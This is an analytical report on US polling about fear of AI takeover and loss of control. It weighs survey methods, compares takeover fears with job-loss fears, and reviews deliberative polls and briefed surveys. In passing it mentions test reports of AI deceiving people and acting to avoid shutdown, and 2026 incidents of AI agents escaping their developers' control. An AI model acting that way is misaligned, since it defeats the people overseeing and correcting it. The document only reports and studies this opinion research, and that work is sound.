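The Future of Life Institute's survey did more than most to connect what people know with what they want. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette described "expert-level AI" to 2,000 adults as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Respondents later read about "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They read that it could "outmaneuver human organizations", and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Both descriptions mentioned that proponents expect benefits and critics warn of risks.

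The results therefore describe people who had just read a short briefing, some of it alarming. Without a comparison group that didn't read the briefing, nobody can tell how many respondents already had an opinion.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge by listing 16 capabilities and asking when AI would have each one, with answers ranging from "already can" to "never". It classed the 24% who got at least 12 right as high scorers and the 15% who got seven or fewer right as low scorers. The other 61% were in between.

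| Considered a good reason | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to build superhuman AI: human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Not to build superhuman AI: impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| To build superhuman AI: solving major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| To build superhuman AI: competing with other countries | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| To build expert-level AI: curing diseases | 91% | 83% | 68% |

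The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be sampling error, even though the low-scoring group contained only about 300 people. But for several reasons, the gap may not mean that people fear AI more as they learn more about it.

The scoring key depends on the authors' judgement of what AI can do. Some items are plain facts, such as that AI can recommend films. But the key also counts it as correct that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Researchers had reported both behaviours in tests by then, though whether software really "deceives" anyone is partly a matter of interpretation. These two items also make the result somewhat circular. Someone who believes that AI deceives people and resists shutdown gets two extra points, enough to move from the moderate group to the high one, and also has an obvious reason to worry about extinction. Bryson Gillette could check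 how much this matters by rescoring everyone without those items.

Other answers in the key may go out of date or are open to dispute. The key counts as correct the beliefs that AI can't yet run a successful company, which might be wrong in a few years, and that it can't feel genuine emotions, which is partly a philosophical question.

The form of the question may have confused some people too. Respondents rated each risk on a scale from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason *not* to develop the technology, and 23% called extinction a bad reason. Some of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to worry about. Others may have ticked "bad" to mean that extinction would be bad. If careless readers made that mistake more often and also scored lower on the 16 items, part of the gap between high and low scorers reflects how carefully they read.

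Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits. The gap on curing diseases is 23 points, nearly as large as the gap on losing control of superhuman AI. This suggests low scorers were less inclined to call anything a good reason, for or against. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps range from 0 to 17 points on the benefits of superhuman AI and from 16 to 31 points on its risks.

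Low scorers may have held contradictory views on policy, but the reported figures don't prove it. Some 39% of them supported unrestricted development, and an immediate pause was their second most popular approach. Bryson Gillette doesn't give the percentage of low scorers who supported a pause. If it was above 61%, the two shares would total more than 100%, so some people must have supported both. Among all adults it was 64%, but low scorers were generally more lukewarm about safeguards, so their figure could easily be lower.

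A different comparison gives firmer evidence of weak opinions. When low scorers had to choose one position on superhuman AI, only 23% said companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. So at least 16% of low scorers, about two fifths of those who had supported unrestricted development, didn't support it in this question. An exception for superhuman AI doesn't explain the difference, because even fewer (21%) gave those answers about expert-level AI.

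Self-rated knowledge gives nearly the opposite picture from the test. Among people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who said they worked in AI or machine learning. High scorers on the test were much more cautious, and 72% of them thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until people can control it. A campaigner who wants to stop development and an industry lobbyist who wants to continue it can therefore both cite this survey to claim that informed people agree with them. The lobbyist's figures are probably weaker, because daily users in the Rutgers survey greatly overrated their understanding, and false respondents in online panels often claim expertise they don't have.

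### Testing how firm an opinion is

Weak opinions tend to give themselves away in one of four ways, and pollsters have a test for each.

| Sign of a weak opinion | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People would rather not answer | Offer an explicit "don't know" | Quinnipiac, AI Policy Institute |
| The subject doesn't come to mind | Ask an open question | Existential Risk Observatory |
| The same person's answer keeps changing | Interview the same people again | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
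| Support disappears when it has a price | Follow up with a stated cost | Quinnipiac, in part |

The simplest way to check whether respondents had an opinion is to offer them a "don't know" option. In September 2025 Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) offered "unsure" when it asked whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons. Of those surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a poll from the same summer in which 67% favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place, 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure. Both majorities would remain even if every unsure respondent had taken the other side. However, only 36% strongly favoured the pause, while 31% favoured it "somewhat".

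Far more people decline to give an opinion when a pollster offers not knowing enough as an answer. Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests, or whether respondents didn't know enough about it to say. In April 2025, 54% said they didn't know enough. By March 2026 this had fallen to 46%, and the share who felt unrepresented had risen from 37% to 47%. People didn't think they knew any more about AI than the year before, so many seem to have formed an opinion without feeling better informed.

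People also become less certain as questions get more specific. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1% weren't sure. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% weren't sure. Some of the difference may come from how prominently each question offered "not sure", which the topline doesn't show. But one would also expect this difference if the public wants regulation and hasn't thought about who should do it.

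A stricter test is to ask first whether people have thought about the subject. Bryson Gillette asked how often respondents had thought about AI's long-term effects on society, and about half had done so with some frequency. Low scorers had done so less often than others, yet 70% of them were concerned. Reporting support for a pause separately for people who had and hadn't thought about AI would show how much of it comes from those who hadn't.

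Repeated interviews are more expensive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July 2026 and reports how closely their answers matched.

| Question | Correlation between interviews |
|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
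| New data centres in their area | 0.55 |

People's views on what AI would do to the country were about as consistent as their reports of how often they used it. That is a good result for an opinion, though actual AI use can change in four months, which would make those reports less consistent. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random, as Converse assumed, a correlation of 0.64 would mean about 64% had a fixed opinion. This applies only to the 1,089 people who gave a usable answer both times. If the other 152 had no opinion, the share falls to about 56%. The true share could be higher, because a noisy question also lowers the correlation. None of the centre's questions dealt with loss of control, which is further from most people's experience and might well produce less consistent answers.

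Pollsters have used the fourth test least. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned a slowdown, but in the original question rather than in a follow-up. In a proper follow-up, pollsters return to the people who supported a policy, name a loss they would care about, and count how many change their minds. They should also challenge opponents, for example by asking whether they would support a pause if independent tests found that a system could evade shutdown. Some people change their answer whenever a pollster pushes back, so challenging only one side will make that side look weaker.

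### Whether the incidents of 2026 made opinion firmer

By autumn 2026 Americans had heard a great deal about AI agents escaping their developers' control. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures suggest that hearing about this risk made it come to mind more easily. General attitudes toward AI hardly changed. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in late September. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same in October as in February.

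In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking mainly of people misusing AI.

People can come to hold an opinion more strongly even if it becomes no more common. Opposition to new data centres nearby became both more common and stronger between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys. It rose from 49% to 61%, and all of the increase was in strong opposition, which went from 31% to 44%. The share expecting AI's effect on the country to be very negative barely changed, from 22% in the spring to 21% in the summer. Those interviews ended in July, before the September warnings. A Rutgers survey that ended on 1 August did find more intense feeling about AI in general, with 30% of Americans angry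 about it, up from 19% in late 2024.

Opinion can also change direction. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, with the sharpest decline among young adults. The public may have been responding sensibly to events, but attitudes could improve again.

A steady poll result doesn't show whether people's views have become firmer. If 64% say AI is moving too fast in two successive polls, the same people may have said so both times. But if people's first answers had no bearing on their second, 23% of the public would have switched away from "too fast", another 23% would have switched to it, and the total would still be 64%. To find out which is closer to the truth for loss of control, a pollster has to ask the same people again, preferably after a few months without a major incident. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93% of its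 spring respondents for its summer survey, and a panel like that could do this by adding one question.

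## Comparing fear of AI takeover with fear of job loss

In June 2026, 71% of Americans predicted that AI would lead to fewer jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The similar percentages are very little evidence that Americans fear AI takeover about as much as unemployment, because Pew asked for a forecast and Quinnipiac asked about a feeling.

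Pew asked about jobs in "the U.S. over the next 20 years," and respondents could answer more, fewer, not much difference or not sure. A retired person could expect fewer jobs without minding much. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, a possibility that can concern even people who think it unlikely.

When pollsters ask for a forecast in both cases, far more people expect job loss than extinction. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, well under half of Pew's figure for jobs. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that when Quinnipiac asked for a forecast in May 2023, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. The increase from 54% to 73% isn't evidence of growing fear, because the earlier question was about what AI will do and the later one about what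 it could do.

The time span in the question matters too. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll that month with no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Questions about jobs usually do have a time limit. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in surveys before 2025, about 75% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years. Over a 10-year span, then, roughly eight times as many people expected job losses as thought extinction at least moderately likely. The comparison is still uneven, because extinction is the worst possible outcome of a takeover, while "fewer jobs" could mean a small decline.

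Job loss is also easier to picture. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He described self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. On AI killing people, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where it was going to land. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may dwell more on job loss because it is concrete and they feel they can do something about it. In its survey, everyday worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. But "harm" could include extinction as well as unemployment, so this doesn't show that people worry more about job loss because it is easier to picture.

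### Jobs in general and one's own job

Three pollsters have repeated a forecast about jobs, and all of them found more pessimism in 2026.

| Pollster | Forecast | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac University | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Gallup | Fewer US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |

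Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) gives a similar figure, 72%, using an agree/disagree question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 58% expecting a negative effect on employment, but its question included a middle option for equal good and harm, which 23% chose. Majorities therefore expect job losses across pollsters and question formats.

Young adults account for much of the recent change. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, a larger share than in any older generation. Pew and Quinnipiac both recruit people at random, so their results can't be explained by the bogus respondents in opt-in panels who claim to be young.

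Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023. Other polls include people who don't work, which may be why their figures are lower. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) puts the share at 23% of all adults, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center puts it at 29%.

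| Survey | Worried, all adults | Not working | Worried, workers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| Verasight, December 2025–January 2026 | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | | | 30% |

Annenberg's figure is probably higher because its question also covered reduced hours and set no time limit, while Verasight asked only about losing a job to AI in 2026.

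People can be right to fear more for the country's jobs than for their own, although one of Quinnipiac's commentators called this gap a "Workforce Paradox". If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would the four workers in five who expected to keep theirs. People also worry more about society than about themselves when the subject is AI in general. In an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

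Human extinction leaves no such gap between personal and societal risk, because it would kill everyone. Campaigners can therefore choose between two misleading comparisons. Takeover looks like the dominant fear if they compare Quinnipiac's 73% with the 30% of workers who fear for their own jobs, but it seems to come second if they use Gallup's 79% instead. It is fairer to compare answers to the same kind of question about each risk to society as a whole.

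### Rating each fear and choosing between them

Quinnipiac has used the same four-point scale of concern for several AI questions since April 2025.

| Concern | Very | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders spreading fake or misleading information with AI (April 2025) | 63% | 23% | 86% |
| Young people losing the ability to think for themselves (April 2025) | 54% | 29% | 83% |
| AI in general (March 2026) | 38% | 42% | 80% |
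| Future AI threatening human survival (September 2026) | 38% | 35% | 73% |
| One's own job becoming obsolete, workers only (March 2026) | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The totals for the first four differ by no more than 13 points, but the shares who were very concerned differ by 25. An adviser who has only a total should therefore ask for the share who were very concerned. The table has no row for job losses across the economy because Quinnipiac asked people to forecast those rather than how concerned they were.

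As many people were very concerned about human survival in September as were very concerned about AI in general in March. Different people answered each time, so this could be a coincidence, but some respondents may express the same general unease about AI whatever risk a pollster names. Travis M. found that people who worried about one of 16 possible problems with AI tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, so one concern accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in another. Some of this correlation could come from people who choose high numbers on every scale. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate risks rather than their own concern, and found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. Fear of takeover therefore probably reflects both general unease about AI and a separate belief about that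 risk.

In Quinnipiac's forced choice that September, 52% were more concerned about human misuse of AI and 33% about autonomous agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity and 12% had no opinion. At least 40% of adults must therefore have been concerned about human survival without choosing autonomous agents as the greater concern. These answers are consistent, because people could fear both and fear human misuse more. It would be wrong to report that "only a third fear rogue AI", since the 33% excludes such people.

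Ratings have the opposite weakness, since they let people call everything important. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, roughly 8 in 10 rated protecting workers highly, and about as many did so for keeping AI under human control, so at least about 60% must have rated both highly. Fortune's headline mentioned human control but not workers, though the results would have equally supported the reverse.

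Respondents may interpret "human control" differently. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Someone who wanted a person rather than a program to decide on their loan could rate human control extremely important without having thought about AI takeover.

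Two risks can tie on ratings but differ widely in a forced choice. Suppose 100 people hold these levels of concern on a scale from 0 to 10, and a pollster counts 6 or more as "concerned".

| Group | People | Job loss | Takeover | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about both, jobs more | 60 | 9 | 7 | Job loss |
| Worried about both, takeover more | 20 | 7 | 9 | Takeover |
| Hardly worried | 20 | 3 | 2 | Job loss |

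If respondents rate each risk, 80% are concerned about job loss and 80% about takeover. If they have to pick the worse one, 80% choose job loss and 20% choose takeover. Both results are accurate, but the forced choice can't show how close the two fears are. If the 60 people in the first row had rated takeover at 8.9, the result would still be 80% to 20%. The forced choice also counts the 20 people who hardly worry about either risk as if they feared job loss.

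### Where takeover ranks

The most direct comparison comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026). Its pollster asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption. The article gives no percentages, so the difference could be small. "Disruption in the economy" also covers more than job loss, and the poll came before the September warnings about AI.

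In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. An estimated 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. That result is now dated. By 2026, 34% of a small sample surveyed by the Existential Risk Observatory named AI or something similar when asked for three likely causes without prompting. These respondents could give three answers instead of one, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much opinion changed.

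A newer survey by Clearer Thinking ranked concerns about AI instead of causes of extinction. Participants rated each of 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Job elimination ranked fourth, ceding more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth.

In that order, the top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down, but many of the differences lower in the list could be due to chance. Even superintelligence had an average rating above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The definitions may also have affected the order. Participants read that superintelligence was a "hypothetical scenario", a phrase that appeared in none of the other 15 short definitions. Those who saw a longer description of ceding control read about advertising and video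 recommendations, which are very different from a system that nobody can shut down.

The top three concerns all involve people using AI against other people. That fits Quinnipiac's forced choice a year later, in which respondents chose misuse over autonomous agents by 19 points. It also fits an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, described in GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*. In that poll, 77% worried about political chaos caused by US rivals, and 71% about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Fear of misuse is therefore fairly clearly ahead of fear of loss of control, and probably somewhat ahead of fear of job loss.

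People probably fear job loss more than takeover too, but the evidence for that is thinner. Job loss leads by a wide margin in forecasts and by an unknown margin in the one poll that asked people to choose between the two. In Clearer Thinking's ratings, its lead over ceding control may be due to chance. If a poll had offered the direct choice since September, the result could easily have been different, given how much news there has been about agents escaping control.

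A ranking also depends on which options a poll offers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. A single electricity option would presumably have drawn 53%, so splitting it in two made its lead look narrow. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, more people expected AI to harm privacy (69%) and children's safety online (61%) than jobs (58%). Loss of control wasn't among the 13 areas the centre asked about in 2026, so the survey can't show where it would rank.

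Open-ended questions don't limit people to a list of answers. Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to say why in their own words. The most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, which is neither job loss nor takeover.

### Concern and the power to mobilise

Campaigners need to know which fear will make people act, and they can't find that out by measuring concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an October 2025 test with 1,063 Americans that aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages at random and picked the most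 and least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Sampling error is a minor problem, because respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total. The small number of messages, only three per theme, is a bigger one. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme's score would have been about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Better-written messages might have changed how the themes ranked. The researchers are unlikely to have deliberately biased the test against existential risk, since they want governments to prevent AI catastrophes and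 hoped to find messages that would help.

The scores are also relative. A message that everyone found fairly compelling would come last if the other 17 were slightly more compelling, so the test doesn't show that existential risk leaves people unmoved. Respondents only judged which messages were compelling and didn't have to sign a petition, and people may be poor judges of what would make them act.

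The same researchers cite a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The researchers put concern about loss of control at around 60% in several polls, including this one. The two fears were therefore about equally common, although messages about jobs did much better than messages about existential risk in the American message test.

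The difference may be partly because people act when they can see what is at stake for them and what they could change. The researchers argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. They also raise a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing public opinion and policy, but they argue that the public already had images of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities. If that is right, a threat to human survival can mobilise people once they have seen something like it, and a serious incident in which an AI system escaped control could make the 2025 ranking out of date.

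Job loss may also mobilise people less than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Jain also reports that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. AI has affected those two industries most so far, which fits the idea that people want action once they can see the damage. But voters oppose bans in most other industries, so the 71% who expect fewer jobs haven't endorsed a general ban on automation.

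### Whether policy should follow the ranking

Some commentators treat the two fears as competing for attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who want to set aside talk of existential risk and focus on AI's immediate risks. If worry about one risk reduced worry about the other, policymakers would have a reason to choose between them.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about immediate harms, and found no consistent effect. In their second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, their ratings were slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been chance. Immediate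 harms, including job losses, remained the greater concern whichever headlines people had read.

In that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones over the next 10 years, but rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. It is odd to rate human extinction about as bad as biased software, and the scale may have been too short for people to express the difference. Still, the public seems to rank existential risk lower mainly because it considers that risk less likely. Policymakers also have to consider how bad each outcome would be and whether anything can prevent it, so they can have good reason to address both risks even if one is less likely.

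The two fears also call for different measures. Retraining and wage insurance would help people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't help anyone shut down a dangerous system. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that public pressure over everyday harms could still produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This is plausible for harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide, which might well lead legislators to require testing, but less plausible for unemployment, because a system can pass every safety test and still replace workers. The researchers themselves warn that campaigns over everyday harms could stall at measures like age limits on chatbots.

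Slowing AI development might address both fears, so an adviser shouldn't present all support for a slowdown as fear of takeover. An adviser also shouldn't drop a safeguard against takeover just because more people expect job losses.

Ranking is useful when the two aims compete, for instance over an agency's budget or a committee's time. A pollster could then ask people to divide 100 points between protecting jobs, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Someone who split the points 40, 30 and 30 would be putting jobs first by a small margin, which neither a rating nor a forced choice can show.

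## Finding out what people think after learning more

Most people who answer a poll about AI takeover spend a few seconds on each question, and many have never heard anyone argue about the subject. Researchers have two ways to find out what people think after learning more. In a deliberative poll, they survey a random sample, have its members read balanced briefings, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In a briefed survey, they include the background and the arguments in an ordinary questionnaire, with no discussion.

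### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 since, by the count of Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*. The full procedure has six steps:

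1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and ask its members for their views on a list of specific proposals.
2. They write a briefing with the case for and against each proposal, and experts from opposing sides check it.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups, with a moderator who stops anyone from dominating.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
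5. Participants answer the first questionnaire again, without seeing their earlier answers.
6. A control group that took no part in the discussions answers both questionnaires too.

The control group matters a great deal for AI because an incident in the news could change opinions during the event. Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 65% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 7 points of the participants' rise, and the news or answering twice accounts for the other 5.

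Organisers sometimes leave out part of the procedure. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three Stanford events, one of which had no control group, so the researchers couldn't compare its participants with people who hadn't deliberated. Deliberative polls don't always use probability samples either. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes how the research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters for America in One Room, a 2019 event, by drawing home addresses at random. But for a deliberation on California's long-term future, California 100 found potential participants through YouGov's opt-in panel.

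Fishkin claims that the second questionnaire shows what the public would think if everyone had the time and information to consider the issue properly. An ordinary poll measures what the public thinks now, so it could find 48% in favour of a pause while a deliberative poll found 35%, and both could be right.

### Deliberations about AI

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI regulation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. They also considered consumers' rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop these algorithms and those that use them.

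None of this concerned loss of control. A landlord can switch off a program that screens tenants, and the dispute is over who should be responsible for its mistakes. Participants' conclusions about the Colorado proposals are therefore not evidence about AI takeover.

The event was also small. Suppose people's answers to the two questionnaires correlate at about 0.64, as answers about AI's impact did in the Annenberg panel. The change in support for a proposal would then have to differ from the control group's by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, or by about 15 points for the Colorado participants. A Colorado legislator could therefore learn about large changes of opinion from this deliberation, but not moderate ones.

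Seven months later, the legislature rewrote the law. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that a technology trade association central to the negotiations praised the result as a compromise and a coalition of labour and consumer groups also welcomed it. According to the privacy think tank FPF (2026), the new version changes how developers and users of AI share liability, gives companies 60 days to correct violations, and delays the law's effective date to January 2027. The division of liability was one of the subjects participants had discussed, so their views on it may no longer apply to the current law.

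Two other deliberative polls left participants more favourable to AI. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes one on whether governments should use AI to help place refugees, assign people to welfare-to-work schemes and decide on parole. After learning about these uses, participants supported them more. The same page covers a 2023 forum on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Positive views of AI became more common, especially among people who had known little about it. In their report on the forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) also found that users and non-users of AI moved closer together.

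An AI-assisted platform moderated the Meta discussions. Taking part in a pleasant, orderly discussion run by software might by itself make people trust AI more, and the control groups had no such experience. A small increase in trust might not matter much for the questions the forum covered, such as whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots. But in a deliberation on whether people can keep AI under control, it could distort the main result, so human moderators would be worth their cost.

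Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll on loss of control yet. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes the closest in subject, a forum on AI agents that Stanford ran in November 2025 with 503 participants in the United States and India. It covered how agents should behave, but not what governments should do if people can't stop them.

Citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of residents drafts recommendations, haven't filled the gap either. In the same month, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals on AI, published in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Their main worries were cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the consensus recommendations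 of a five-week inquiry into AI risks. But the participants were members of a campaign group who had registered for the inquiry, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so their consensus isn't evidence of what the public would conclude.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. A report featured by the Social Science Research Council recommends using the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to give citizens a say. An assembly on the pace of development would come much closer to the topic of loss of control than any held so far.

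### Briefed surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation specialises in surveys that brief respondents before asking their views. Its questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* went to 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 and took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read about AI's benefits, such as new drugs and economic growth, and about concerns including false information, biased decisions and stolen data. They then considered six proposals.

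The longest section dealt with a proposal to test AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or medical treatment. Respondents read ten arguments, alternately for and against the proposal, and rated how convincing each one was.

| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% |
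| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already hold companies liable | 62% |
| Insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies have no interest in harming customers | 59% |
| Many programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

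After all this, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Between 74% and 80% favoured each of the other five proposals, which were audits of programs already in use, disclosure of how companies trained them, labels on deepfakes, a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision.

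Majorities found each of the ten arguments convincing, including arguments that contradict each other, so the individual percentages probably partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever is presented. Comparing the percentages is more informative. The most convincing argument against testing, about officials' bias, persuaded fewer people than the least convincing argument for it. Since 69% found the argument about bias convincing and 79% favoured testing, at least 48% of respondents did both, which an ordinary agree/disagree question can't show.

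The 79% still includes some reluctant supporters. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", only 70% rated it above 5, so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points came from people who found it just tolerable or worse.

Like the Future of Life Institute's survey, this one had no comparison group that skipped the briefing, so it doesn't show how much the briefing changed people's minds. It also drew on opt-in panels, including Cint's, though the researchers used trap questions to remove dishonest respondents.

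The briefing did tell respondents that some experts thought highly autonomous programs could become "uncontrollable by humans" and cause massive harm, while others considered this an exaggeration. It classed the concern as "long term or hypothetical" and said it would return to it, but the only related proposal that followed was the weapons treaty. The proposed tests covered legality, good practice, privacy, security and bias, but not a system's ability to evade shutdown. Legislators therefore can't infer from the 79% figure whether people would support tests for loss of control. Anyone reusing the text today would also have to replace the word "hypothetical", because AI agents have escaped their developers' control since then.

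Other groups use shorter versions of the format. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that tested 79 economic policies with arguments for and against. Such a survey can rank many proposals, but respondents learn much less about each one.

### The audience at Harvard

The best-known measurement of how learning about AI takeover changes people's minds comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better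 because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

Before and after learning more, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 gave the same answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

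| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
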